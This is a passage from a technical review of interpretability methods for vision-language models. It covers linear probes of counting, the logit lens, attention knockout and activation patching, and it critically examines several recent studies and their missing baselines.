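Probes also differ in how much they can compute. The more a probe can compute, the more likely it is to work out the count itself instead of reading a count already present in $h$. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, compared logistic regression with three other probes. A rounding probe multiplies $h$ by a single weight vector and rounds the result, so it works only if the counts lie in order and evenly spaced along one direction. A circular probe projects $h$ onto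 a plane and reads the count from the angle, as on a clock face. The third and most flexible probe was a network with a hidden layer of 512 units. For the smallest model in the study, this network has over 400,000 weights and was trained on 936 pictures.

### Control labels, untrained models and new styles

Hewitt and Liang proposed control labels in 2019 as a check on memorization. Suppose a set repeats each layout of dots in several colours, with some colours in the training set and others in the test set. The researcher gives every layout a random number from one to nine, the same for all its colours, and trains a second probe to predict it. The random number has nothing to do with the number of dots, so this probe can beat 11 percent only by recognizing layouts. Subtracting its accuracy gives a measure called selectivity:

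$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{count}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

An untrained-model baseline repeats the experiment on a copy of the model with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, its success on the trained model is not evidence that the model learned to represent counts.

Testing the probe on pictures in a different style shows whether it relies on something merely correlated with the count. For example, a probe that relies on total black area will fail on the constant-area version of the dot pictures. Photographs are a harder test for a probe trained on dots, but failure is less informative because the model may represent the number of dogs differently from the number of dots.

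El-Shangiti and colleagues report neither control labels nor an untrained baseline, and they trained and tested each probe within one dataset. They point out that logistic regression and the circular probe did about as well as the larger network, which is a fair reply to the worry that a flexible probe might do the counting itself. But their shapes have a fixed size, so the coloured area grows with the count, and even a very simple probe could be reading area instead of number.

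### The logit lens

The model's output layer, the matrix $E$, is itself a linear classifier over the vocabulary. The logit lens applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there:

$$P^{\ell} = \operatorname{softmax}(E h_N^{\ell})$$

As before, the formula leaves out the final normalization step. The lens needs no training, so it can't memorize anything, but it reveals less than a probe because a hidden state may contain the count in directions that $E$ doesn't read. A related method, the tuned lens, first learns a linear translation for each layer. It can recover more, but it needs the same precautions as a probe because it is trained.

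Che and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, using pictures of dots. The correct number began to appear among the ten highest-scoring words between layers 19 and 26, and it ranked first by layers 27 and 28. A place in the top ten is weak evidence, though, because the prompt asked for only a number, so all ten digits may have been near the top. The gap between the correct digit's score and the other digits' scores would be more informative.

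### Right counts behind wrong answers

El-Shangiti and colleagues tested InternVL2 with 1 and 4 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion. They made four datasets of 1,170 pictures, each showing one to nine shapes, and added CountBench, a set of real-world images. For every layer, they trained one probe to predict the true count from the last position, another to predict the model's own answer, and a third to predict whether that answer was wrong.

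On the generated pictures, every kind of probe except the rounding one predicted the true count with an F1 score above 80 percent, and nearly 100 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. F1 is close to accuracy when all counts are equally common. The researchers report each probe's score at its best layer, which they chose on the held-out pictures, so the scores are probably a little too high.

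The gap between probe and answer is widest in InternVL2-1B, which answered only 26.5 percent of the pictures with mixed colours and shapes correctly. If its probe was right on 80 percent of them, it must have been right on at least 73 percent of the pictures the model got wrong, because at most 26.5 of those 80 points can have come from pictures the model got right. Zhou and colleagues used pictures of altered animals, in which the correct count conflicts with a strong language prior, and recovered the right count in about half of the failures of a 3-billion-parameter model.

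Probes for the true count stopped improving at earlier layers than probes for the model's answer, which peaked near the final layer. El-Shangiti and colleagues also used a measure called SVCCA to compare the hidden-state directions that the two kinds of probe use. SVCCA is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was close to 0 for the circular and larger-network probes and somewhat higher for the linear ones. The researchers conclude that the model stores the true count and its answer in misaligned directions.

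That conclusion needs another baseline, the similarity between two probes trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. Those probes might also use different directions, since a hidden state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and several directions may carry the count. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 92.3 percent of one dataset correctly, so the labels for its two probes were almost identical. Low similarity between the probes on that dataset would reflect a weakness of the measure rather than misalignment in the model.

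The error detectors reached an F1 above 90 percent on InternVL2-1B, but a detector that flags every answer as wrong would also score high. If a share $e$ of the answers is wrong, such a detector has an F1 of $2e/(1+e)$ for the "wrong" class, which is 85 percent at 26.5 percent accuracy. The trained detectors could also have relied on the number of objects, because models make more errors on crowded pictures. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect this of the detectors they trained on the image encoder, and the same could be true of those trained on the language model.

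They then asked the model again whenever a detector flagged its answer, showing it that answer with the message "That's definitely wrong." and a request for the correct count. The table gives accuracy on the pictures with mixed colours and shapes. For the "random" column, they asked again about roughly as many pictures as the detector flagged, but chose them at random.

| Model | First answer | Ask again about all | Random | Detector |
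|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.5% | 23.5% | 24.0% | 31.8% |
| InternVL2-4B | 34.6% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 71.5% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 84.3% | 80.3% | 83.8% |

The largest gain with this message is 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B, averaged over four detectors. Asking again about every picture gives slightly more, so most of that gain comes from the second question rather than from the detector. The detector does matter for InternVL2-1B, since asking again about every picture lowers that model's accuracy. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the detector beat asking again about every picture in 12, lost in 7 and tied in 1. Its average gain over the first answer was 5.3 points on the generated pictures and 6.4 points on CountBench. With a different message, about recounting step by step, InternVL2-1B gained 16.7 points on one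 dataset.

### The output layer as a suspect

Alghisi and colleagues trained linear probes on the five text-generating models in their counting study, which have 7 to 10 billion parameters. The probes were linear support vector machines, which are fitted to leave the widest gap between classes. They were evaluated with three-fold cross-validation, using each third of the pictures once as the test set. At every layer, the researchers probed the hidden state at the last position, the hidden state at the last image position, the average over the image positions and the average over the whole sequence.

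For most models, a probe could recover the count from the average of the image encoder's vectors. In the early language-model layers, the average over the image positions worked better than the last image position, but the difference shrank in later layers. This fits with attention gathering information into the later positions. After the final layer, a probe on the last position was almost always right, while LLaVA-OneVision's own output layer scored about 30 points lower from the same hidden state. Alghisi and colleagues found the same pattern in the other models and concluded that the output layer is the main source of counting errors.

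To test this, they retrained only the output layer, on 4,860 pictures with new positions and new objects such as white stars and coloured plus signs. Accuracy on the original shapes rose by 13.6 to 21.2 points, to an average of 78.1 percent. Separate training on photographs raised accuracy on photographs by an average of 4.5 points.

The gains partly support the claim. The output layer is linear, like the probe, so if the probe's near-perfect score reflected a general code for number, retraining should have brought the models close to 100 percent. Unlike the retrained models, the probes were trained and tested on the same 24 kinds of object. Each of the 729 layouts also appears once for every kind of object, so if the cross-validation split these copies at random, nearly every test layout was also in the training set. The 22-point shortfall may reflect how much of the probe's success was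 specific to these pictures.

Blaming the output layer is also partly a choice, because if the final hidden state contains the count in directions that $E$ doesn't use, one could fix either $E$ or the earlier layers that produce the state. The models also still preferred the answer "nine" after retraining, and Alghisi and colleagues themselves trace that bias to somewhere deeper in the model.

### Counting past the training range

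*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* studies a counting failure created on purpose in a very small model, with two encoder layers and two language-model layers. The training data included counts up to 99 for characters in text but only up to 49 for black stones on a Go board. The number of white stones varied independently by up to 30, so the model could not infer the answer from the total number of stones. The model counted perfectly up to 49 black stones and was never right from 50 on, although it could still count 99 characters.

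The probe that detects single stones was trained only on boards with up to 49 of them, but it gave the correct total on boards with up to 120. This rules out the explanation that the encoder can't tell stones apart on crowded boards. The result doesn't show that the model itself represents a total, because code adds up the probe's detections.

A comparison task gives better evidence of that. The model received a board and a list of characters and had to answer whether there were as many stones as characters. With 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy declined within this range and fell to chance from 100 stones on. The model could therefore use quantities that it couldn't name. The researchers attribute the failure to the step that turns a quantity into a number word. Training may have caused this failure directly.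 No picture had a correct answer above 49, so the model could have learned never to give a higher answer for a board.

### Objects that get harder to locate

In the CountingTricks study, Le and colleagues attached small object detectors after the image encoder, after the projector, and in the language model. Each detector had about 2 million trainable parameters and had to draw a box around every shape. Average precision, which is 1 for perfect detection, fell from 0.554 at the projector to 0.282 in the language model for Qwen2.5-VL, and from 0.705 to 0.372 for Qwen3-VL. Le and colleagues conclude that visual evidence for counting fades inside the language model.

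Their detectors measured where the objects are, and a model can still represent how many circles there are after losing their outlines. A detected box was correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least half. The result is therefore compatible with the near-perfect count probes that Alghisi and colleagues trained on language-model layers.

The choice of layer also matters here. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) examined the vectors that attention copies from image positions in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. These vectors became more useful for marking out objects until layers 14 and 15, then much less useful. At their best, they outperformed the projector's output on all six tasks in the study. So the language model first improves the spatial information and later loses it, and a detector attached to a late layer would miss the earlier improvement.

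### When the label comes from the model's behaviour

All the probes above, except those that predict the model's own answers or errors, learn from facts about the picture. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a model answered without using its picture. Nobody can observe this, so the paper derives a label from the model's answers to questions, mostly medical ones, with and without the image. It labels the response with the image mirage-like if both answers agreed and used similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model without the image objected that it couldn't see one. Other cases were discarded as ambiguous.

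Questions with different labels usually differ in wording, which a probe could detect. The researchers therefore had another model paraphrase each question four times and kept pairs of paraphrases with the same image but opposite labels. On test sets of these pairs, where guessing gives 50 percent, linear probes were right 65 to 75 percent of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 57 to 72 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B. A simple classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 58 to 67 percent of the time for Ovis and 45 to 59 percent for Qwen. The probes' advantage over this classifier was about 13 points on radiology questions for both models, but only 1 point on one set of medical exam questions for Ovis.

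Some of the higher scores may simply come from detecting the model's written response. A probe on the difference between hidden states with and without the image reached 96 to 97 percent on the radiology pairs. The response in the run without the image determined the label. If the saved states from that run include the response, as they do in the run with the image, the probe only has to detect a response saying that the model couldn't see anything.

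The label is also uncertain. A model that says a dog has four legs both with and without a picture may still have counted them in the picture. The probe may therefore be predicting how the model would answer without an image rather than whether it used the image it had. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their label a proxy and their evidence correlational. They hypothesize that models sometimes answer from the text and sometimes from an imagined image.

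### Where the studies place the failure

| Study | Models | What the researchers measured | Where they place the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alghisi and colleagues | Five, 7–10 billion parameters | Count | Output layer |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | Four, 1–8 billion | Count, answer and error | Mismatch between count directions and answer directions |
| *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck* | A four-layer model, then Qwen3-VL-32B | Stones on the board | Step from quantity to number word |
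| Le and colleagues | Several, including Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL | Boxes around objects | Language-model layers |
| Che and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Clusters of hidden states | Overlapping states for larger counts |

The studies in the first three rows agree that the model has the information but fails to turn it into the right word. They disagree about which part of the model causes the failure. Che and colleagues instead attribute the errors to the hidden states themselves, which formed separate clusters for one to four dots on a two-dimensional map but overlapped for higher counts. If the states also overlapped in the original space, which has thousands of dimensions, no output layer could tell those counts apart. But points that overlap on a two-dimensional map may be easy to separate in the original space, so the map doesn't refute the linear probe results. None of these studies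 ran all the measurements on the same model and pictures, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

### Information that the model doesn't use

The main objection to all these probes is that the model may never use what they recover. Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrated this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a 12-layer image classifier with no language model. They trained the classifier to count one to ten black shapes, which it did perfectly. Its answer is computed from one extra position, called the CLS token. They trained linear probes at each layer and swapped hidden states between pictures with different counts to see whether the answer changed.

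Probes could read the count from states that didn't determine the answer. In the final layers, probes on the states at the shapes' positions were over 90 percent accurate, but swapping those states had no effect on the answer. Probes on the CLS token were also about 90 percent accurate by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the last layers.

Probes alone would also have missed positions that affect the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the total from a single shape's position. Yet when Huang and Chang copied the hidden state at that position from the model's run on a picture with two shapes into its run on a picture with one, the answer changed from one to two. They confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of pictures. They suggest that attention was still collecting partial information from the shapes at this depth.

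Che and colleagues raise an objection specific to simple pictures. They write that a linear probe can trivially reach over 99 percent "even before the LVLM processes the input" (LVLM means large vision-language model). They give no measurement, but a short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the first step turns each of $P$ patches into a vector by a fixed linear map. If all dots have the same size and the same position relative to the patch grid, each dot adds the same total change $\delta$ to the sum of the patch vectors. For $n$ dots, the average is

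$$\bar z(n) = \bar z(0) + \frac{n}{P}\,\delta$$

Each added dot shifts the average by the same amount in the same direction, so even the rounding probe can recover the count from it. This works even if the linear map is random, as long as $\delta$ isn't zero.

Probing the last position only partly avoids this problem. The state there contains no information about the image until attention adds some. But an untrained attention layer with small random weights attends to all positions about equally, so it adds roughly the average of the image tokens, which includes information about the count. Measuring how much of a probe's score comes from this effect requires an untrained baseline.

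Simple pictures don't guarantee a perfect probe score at every stage, however. For PaliGemma 2, the probe that Alghisi and colleagues trained on the average encoder output was right only 51 percent of the time, while probes in the language model reached 99 percent. The language model therefore made the count easier to read, but testing whether its training was responsible would again require a random-weight baseline.

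### Steering along a probe direction

A researcher can also test whether a direction matters by pushing the hidden state along it. El-Shangiti and colleagues did this in InternVL2-1B, the only model they steered. They took the weight vectors of their logistic-regression probe for the true count $y$ and for the model's answer $\hat y$, and added the normalized difference to the last position's state $x$ at the probe's best layer:

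$$\tilde x = x + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{D}}\,\frac{w_y - w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat y}\rVert}$$

Here $D$ is the length of the state and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 percent on pictures with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two other datasets. Pushes of the same size in random directions never raised accuracy, and lowered it as they grew stronger. Pushes in the probe's direction also lowered accuracy when they were too strong.

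This partly answers the objection, because the layers after the probed one clearly respond to the direction that the probe found. It does not show that the unmodified model takes its answer from that direction. InternVL2-1B has 896-dimensional states, so at $\alpha = 30$ the added vector is as long as the state, and the researchers tried strengths from 5 to 65. The formula also uses the true count, so the researchers supplied the right answer for every picture, and the model still got more than half of them wrong. A stronger test would push the state towards a randomly chosen number and check whether the model answers with that number.

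On boards within the training range, the Go-board researchers masked one to five of the image tokens in which their probe had detected a black stone, and the model's answer fell by exactly the number of masked stones. This closely links the probe's detections to the answer, but only in a four-layer model and for boards that it already counts correctly.

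## Blocking attention to the image

In a standard decoder, only attention can carry information from the image positions to the answer, so a researcher can test whether a connection matters by blocking it. Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to other chosen positions and measures how much the answer changes. Geva and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to study how text-only language models recall facts. A knockout changes the answer only if the model uses information that passes through the blocked connection, whereas a probe can find information that the model never uses.

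### The procedure

The researcher chooses a set $R$ of reading positions, a set $S$ of source positions and a set $\Lambda$ of layers. The rest is mechanical:

1. Run the model on the picture and question, and record the answer and its probability $p$.
2. In the layers $\Lambda$, change the mask so that no position in $R$ can read from a position in $S$.
3. Run the same input again and record the new probability $p'$ of the same answer.
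4. Compare the two, usually as the relative change $100\,(p'-p)/p$, or compare accuracy over many questions.

In the notation used earlier, where position $i$ reads position $j$, the new mask is

$$M_{ij}^{\ell} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j > i, \text{ or if } i \in R,\ j \in S \text{ and } \ell \in \Lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Papers differ in how they order the indices. Zhang and colleagues use the first index for the attending position in the ordinary mask but for the attended position in the knockout mask. Taken literally, their knockout would stop the image tokens from attending to the question, which the causal mask already prevents, but their text makes the intended direction clear. Below, "last ← image" means that the last position attends to the image tokens, and "question ← image" means that the question tokens do.

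Blocking attention to the image from every later text position, in every layer, is a way to check the code. A standard decoder must then give identical probabilities for any two pictures of the same size. If the probabilities differ, the researcher may have missed a position, such as a line break between the image and the question, or the software may not have applied the new mask. Hybrid models can fail this check even when the code is right, because they have other paths that carry image information to the text.

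### An example with four tokens

Suppose the input has two image tokens and two text tokens, the word "dots" and the final colon. The first image token covers one dot and the second covers two. An earlier layer has stored the total at the word "dots". For simplicity, assume each position passes on a single number. The table gives one attention head's weights from the colon to each position.

| | Image token 1 | Image token 2 | "dots" | Colon |
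|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number passed on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight before blocking | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Weight after blocking last ← image | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The softmax makes the weights add up to one, so after blocking it divides the remaining weights by their sum, which is 0.6:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{k \notin S} A_{ik}}$$

Before blocking, the head's output is $0.10 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 2 + 0.40 \times 3 = 1.9$. Afterwards it is $0.67 \times 3 = 2.0$. The colon can no longer attend to the image directly, but its output hardly changes because "dots" supplies the count. If the value at "dots" had been 0, the output would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.

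The rescaling also makes every source that remains open count 1.67 times as much as before. If the blocked tokens had held 90 percent of the weight, the factor would be ten. Rescaling can therefore give the later layers hidden states unlike those in training, which may cause part of any fall in accuracy. Blocking other connections with a similar total weight gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. Setting the weights to zero after the softmax avoids the rescaling but shrinks the output, here to 1.2.

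### Choosing the layers

Suppose attention in layer 5 copies the count from the image into the hidden state of the word "dots". The hidden state is a running sum, so the count stays there unless a later layer removes it. Blocking the question's attention to the image from layer 10 onward would then change nothing, even though the answer depends entirely on the image. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, explain the small effects of knockouts in late layers in earlier studies this way.

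Zhang and colleagues deleted the image tokens from the last 20 of the 40 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B. Accuracy on their questions stayed the same, and the model answered in about 40 percent less time.

Blocking a single layer can also miss a route because neighbouring layers may carry the same information. When Zhang and colleagues blocked last ← question in LLaVA-1.5-13B on one type of question, the largest drop in the answer's probability was roughly 2 percent with one layer blocked and roughly 60 percent with fifteen. Most studies therefore block a window of several layers and move it up through the model. A wider window gives a larger effect but locates it less precisely. Blocking every layer closes a connection completely, but it doesn't show at what depth the information travels, and it disturbs the model most.

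The 256-million-parameter SmolVLM has 30 layers, so testing question ← image, last ← question and last ← image with a window centred on each layer takes 90 runs per picture, or 8,100 runs for the 90 dot pictures. This is feasible for a model this small. With 90 combinations tested, some effects may appear by chance, so the researcher should confirm the strongest windows on new series of pictures.

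### From the image to the question, then to the answer

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion parameters), LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B and Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B. They chose six types of questions from GQA, a set of questions about photographs with annotated objects. Each type has about 920 questions on average.

| Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | 1,000 |
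| ChooseCat | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | 1,000 |
| ChooseRel | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | 964 |
| CompareAttr | What is common to the bike and the dog? | 570 |
| LogicalObj | Are there either women or men that are running? | 991 |
| QueryAttr | In which part of the image is the dog? | 1,000 |

They picked six question types on which LLaVA-1.5-13B scored above 80 percent and, for each model, analysed only the questions it answered correctly. The results therefore describe only the route that information takes when a model answers correctly. None of the six types has a number as its answer.

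The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B with a window of nine layers. Blocking question ← image in roughly the first five layers lowered the probability of the answer by about 60 percent on average. A second drop, around layer 10, averaged about 21 percent for four of the types and was smaller for CompareAttr and LogicalObj. Blocking last ← question lowered the probability mainly in the middle layers, by up to about 30 percent for ChooseAttr. Blocking last ← image had almost no effect, except a slight one for QueryAttr.

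The drop from blocking last ← question is weak evidence on its own for the text-mediated route. The last position also needs information about what the question asks, and in three of the question types the possible answers are words in the question. Blocking its attention to "wood or metal" would cause a drop even if all the visual information arrived by the direct route. The text-mediated route is the better explanation because blocking last ← image had little effect, while blocking question ← image had a large one.

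To find out what information moves at each depth, Zhang and colleagues separated the image tokens that overlap an object named in the question from the rest. Blocking the question tokens' attention to the other image tokens accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking their attention to the object's tokens accounted for most of the second. They conclude that the question tokens first take in a general impression of the picture and then the details that the question needs. The first step is less certain, because if the named objects cover a small part of the picture, blocking the other tokens cuts far more connections and could have a larger effect for that reason alone. The number of connections can't explain the second drop, where blocking the object's tokens had the larger effect.

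The timing of the answer's appearance also fits this account. Using the logit lens, the researchers found that the probability of the correct answer at the last position rose from near zero to between 20 and 70 percent in the middle layers, just after the second transfer. The answer began with a lower-case letter at that point, and later layers capitalized it.

The other three models showed the same sequence, although the first drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The sequence also appeared on two datasets that require outside knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with detailed captions and used the original language model, Vicuna-13B, information flowed directly from the captions to the last position in the lower layers. The lack of a direct route from the image in LLaVA is therefore not due to how its language model generally handles long inputs.

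### Describing pictures and naming objects

*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) tested longer answers by asking InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 photographs, with and without a knockout. GPT-4 listed the objects in each description, and the researchers compared the two lists using F1, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they share nothing. This matching is noisy, so the score levelled off at about 0.8 even when a knockout had almost no effect.

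Blocking attention from the description's words to the image in every layer gave an F1 of 0.4. The model still named the main objects, such as a cat in a sink, but left out the tap and the toothpaste. All the visual information in these descriptions must have come through the words "describe the image", which don't themselves mention a cat.

The opposite knockout blocked attention from the instruction to the image but not from the description to the image, and F1 fell to zero. Kaduri and colleagues take this as evidence that the instruction's tokens hold an essential summary of the image. However, the sample outputs are refusals, one of which repeats "I'm sorry". A model that has begun to refuse will usually continue, so the score doesn't measure how much detail the model could still access. The knockout may have removed the signal that there was an image.

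Kaduri and colleagues also tested whether the model could answer other questions from the summary. They had the model process the picture with the instruction "describe the image", kept only the hidden states of that instruction, and asked yes-or-no questions. On questions about counts, accuracy was 46.7 percent, about chance, compared with 81.7 percent for the normal model. Adding the 5 percent of image tokens with the highest attention raised accuracy to 85.0 percent. The percentages are consistent with a set of 60 questions, so the apparent advantage over the normal model is probably only two questions. The summary contained little about number, but the model had made it before receiving any question about number.

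*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives more evidence for the direct route. Neo, Ong and colleagues wrote 100 questions about objects in photographs, such as "What is on the bed?", and started LLaVA-1.5-7B's reply with "It is a" so that the next word had to name the object. The table gives the share of correct answers that stayed correct when the last position couldn't attend to certain image tokens.

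| Blocked image tokens | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object and its immediate surroundings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Everything else | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Neo and colleagues conclude that the model extracts information about the object directly from its image tokens in the middle and late layers. Blocking all layers lost a third of the answers, which supports this. The differences between neighbouring windows are less reliable, since 0.82 and 0.89 are only about seven questions apart.

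Another of their experiments suggests that the direct route isn't the main one even here. They overwrote the same image tokens with an average token, which removed the object's information for every position, not just the last. The model then lost 87 percent of its correct answers, compared with 33 percent when only last ← object was blocked. So for most questions, the information could still reach the answer indirectly, perhaps through the question or through the words "It is". Overwriting the tokens also disturbs the model in other ways, so the difference between the two percentages is only a rough guide.

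The studies differ in their tasks, measures and answer formats. A model may also reroute information after a knockout, which "Exchanging hidden states between two images" discusses.

### Counting, with and without written reasoning

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, measured how much counting accuracy fell when they blocked attention to the image from a chosen layer onward. One task asked how many objects of a given colour appeared in a generated scene of six or seven objects. Another used photographs from TallyQA with one to four instances of an object. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, is much larger than a small model.

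When the model gave only the final number, blocking question ← image lowered accuracy on the generated scenes if the block started before about layer 44, and on TallyQA if it started before about layer 24. Blocking attention to the image from the fixed tokens that open the model's reply, which end at the last position, caused no observed loss from any starting layer. Direct answers to counting questions therefore seem to depend on the text-mediated route in this model. The last position may still get information from the image, because changes to answers in opposite directions may have cancelled out, and Osaka and colleagues point out that another route may have made up for the blocked one.

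Blocking the reply's attention to the image did lower accuracy when the model first reasoned step by step in up to 120 words. On the generated scenes, blocking after 32 tokens of the reply lowered accuracy about two thirds as much as blocking after the first token, and blocking after 64 tokens lowered it little. On TallyQA, the loss had faded when blocking began after 32 tokens, and step-by-step answers were no more accurate than direct ones even without blocking. The instruction to reason didn't cause the loss by itself, because a model that received the instruction but had to answer at once lost no accuracy.

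The reason seems to be that the model writes down the information it needs. When the prompt already listed every object with its colour, blocking the image during the reply had no effect on accuracy. When the prompt instead contained a list without colours, or unrelated text of the same length, blocking the image still reduced accuracy. Earlier replies in the conversation had a similar effect. If the model had first said only which quarter of the picture contained a yellow star, it still needed the image to count the green objects there, but not if that reply had also named the colours.

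When testing how information from the image reaches a single answer, it is best to ask the model for only the number. If the model first writes "I see a dot in the top left corner", that text gives the information another path to the answer.

### Measuring a knockout in bits

Wu and colleagues looked at changes inside the model rather than in accuracy. In each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the image positions and, separately, over the question positions, then estimated how much information about the answer each average contains. Their method divides this information into four parts: what both averages contain, what only the image average contains, what only the question average contains, and what requires both together.

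Wu and colleagues used six GQA types with the same names as those of Zhang and colleagues. In the final layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the part found only in the question average made up about 82 percent of the total. The part found only in the image average was largest in the early layers and then declined. They conclude that the model translates visual evidence into its language representation. The abstract reports that the part requiring both averages is below 2 percent, but the mean of the values in the paper's table is about 6 percent.

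Wu and colleagues then blocked the question tokens from attending to the image tokens (question ← image) in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. Total information rose by 8.6 percent for ChooseRel, 4.1 percent for LogicalObj and 10.0 percent for QueryAttr, and fell by 0.7 to 2.1 percent for the other three question types. They interpret the increases as the result of a less efficient, indirect route.

However, a simpler prediction of the paper's account fails. When question ← image attention is blocked everywhere, the hidden states at the question positions can't contain visual information, except what a token between the image and the question passes on. If most of the information in those states had come from the image, the block should have removed most of it. Instead, the part found only in the question average rose by up to 9.5 percent and never fell by more than 3.3 percent. This suggests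 that the estimate mostly reflects the wording of the questions or an artefact of the method. The account could still be right, because the paper measures information about the model's own output score, and the knockout may have made that score more dependent on the text.

The size of the estimates is another reason for caution, because some totals exceed 30 bits, while an answer drawn from 1,000 equally common ones carries only about 10. A continuous score can carry more, and Wu and colleagues describe their target as discrete in one place and as a score in another. They advise against reading much into the absolute values. They also report no accuracy for the blocked model in their main results, so the experiment adds little evidence about which route the answer depends on.

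### Why attention weight is no measure of use

The amount of attention a model gives to the image doesn't reliably measure how much it uses the image, though many papers plot it for that purpose. Position $j$ contributes $A_{ij} W h_j$, so a large weight $A_{ij}$ contributes little if $W$ maps the hidden state $h_j$ to a small vector. The contribution may also be large but the same for every picture, in which case it can't help the model distinguish three dots from four.

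A small attention weight on the image can also mislead, because text tokens may carry visual information. In InternVL2-76B, the tokens of the instruction to describe the image made up less than 5 percent of the input but received over 60 percent of the attention from the words of the description. The knockouts by Kaduri and colleagues suggest that the model used these tokens as a summary of the image, not just as instructions.

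In the same study, attention to the image was highest in about the first five layers, fell sharply, and rose moderately between layers 20 and 40. But when Kaduri and colleagues allowed the text to read from the image only in layers 20 to 40, F1 stayed between 0.75 and 0.81, about the same as without a knockout. The model therefore did not need the text to read from the image in the layers where attention to the image was highest.

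Researchers had already debated this for text models. Wu and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace, who found in 2019 that attention weights can correlate only weakly with other measures of a word's importance and that quite different weights can produce similar predictions. Osaka and colleagues add that attention to the image may fade during a long answer while blocking it does no less damage.

### Turning attention up

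If a model makes mistakes because it neglects the image, raising its attention to the image should help. The simplest way is to add a constant $\beta$ to the scores of all image tokens before the softmax. If they held a share $s$ of the attention, their new share is

$$s' = \frac{s\,e^{\beta}}{s\,e^{\beta} + 1 - s}$$

Blocking is the extreme case in which $\beta$ is minus infinity. In the four-token example, the image tokens hold 40 percent of the weight. Setting $\beta$ to 0.69 doubles their weights before rescaling and raises their share to 57 percent. The head's output falls from 1.9 to 1.86, slightly further from the true count of three, because the additional attention is taken partly from the word "dots", which already held the total.

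Neo and colleagues mention proposals to reduce the number of invented objects in descriptions by raising attention to the image. In their CountingTricks study, Le and colleagues tried Modality Attention Share, which encourages the model to keep at least a minimum share of its attention on the image while it answers. It improved counting by only about 1 percent. Even the best model in that study was wrong about half the time, so nearly all the errors remained.

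A gain this small suggests that the total amount of attention to the image isn't what limits these models, but they could still be attending to the wrong parts of it. A model can meet a minimum share for the whole image by attending to empty background. Neo and colleagues speculate that directing attention to particular objects might work better, though they didn't test it. Even that would help only if the image tokens contain the count in a form that the later layers can use. If the model fails when it turns a quantity into a number word, as several of the probing studies concluded, more attention to the dots won't correct the answer, because the error happens later.

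## Exchanging hidden states between two images

In activation patching, the researcher takes hidden states from a run on one picture, inserts them into a run on another, and checks whether the answer changes to fit the first picture. This changes the information passing through the model's connections but leaves them all open, whereas attention knockout closes a connection to test whether the model can answer without it.

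### From three dots to five

Take two pictures of the same size. One shows three black dots, and the other shows the same three dots plus two more. The question for both is "How many dots?", so the inputs have the same number of tokens and every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the five-dot picture and save the hidden state at every position after every layer.
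2. Run it on the three-dot picture and record the probability of "five".
3. Run the three-dot picture again. After a chosen layer $\ell$, replace the hidden states at a chosen group of positions $G$ with those from the five-dot run, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the new probability of "five".

With $x$ for the three-dot input and $\tilde x$ for the five-dot input, the state at position $k$ after the swap is

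$$h'_\ell(x_k) = \begin{cases} h_\ell(\tilde x_k) & \text{if } k \in G \\ h_\ell(x_k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the effect with a restoration score. It divides the rise in the probability of "five" by the full difference between the two runs. With $p_3$, $p_5$ and $p_{\text{patched}}$ for the probability of "five" in the three-dot, five-dot and patched runs, the score is

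$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_3}{p_5 - p_3}$$

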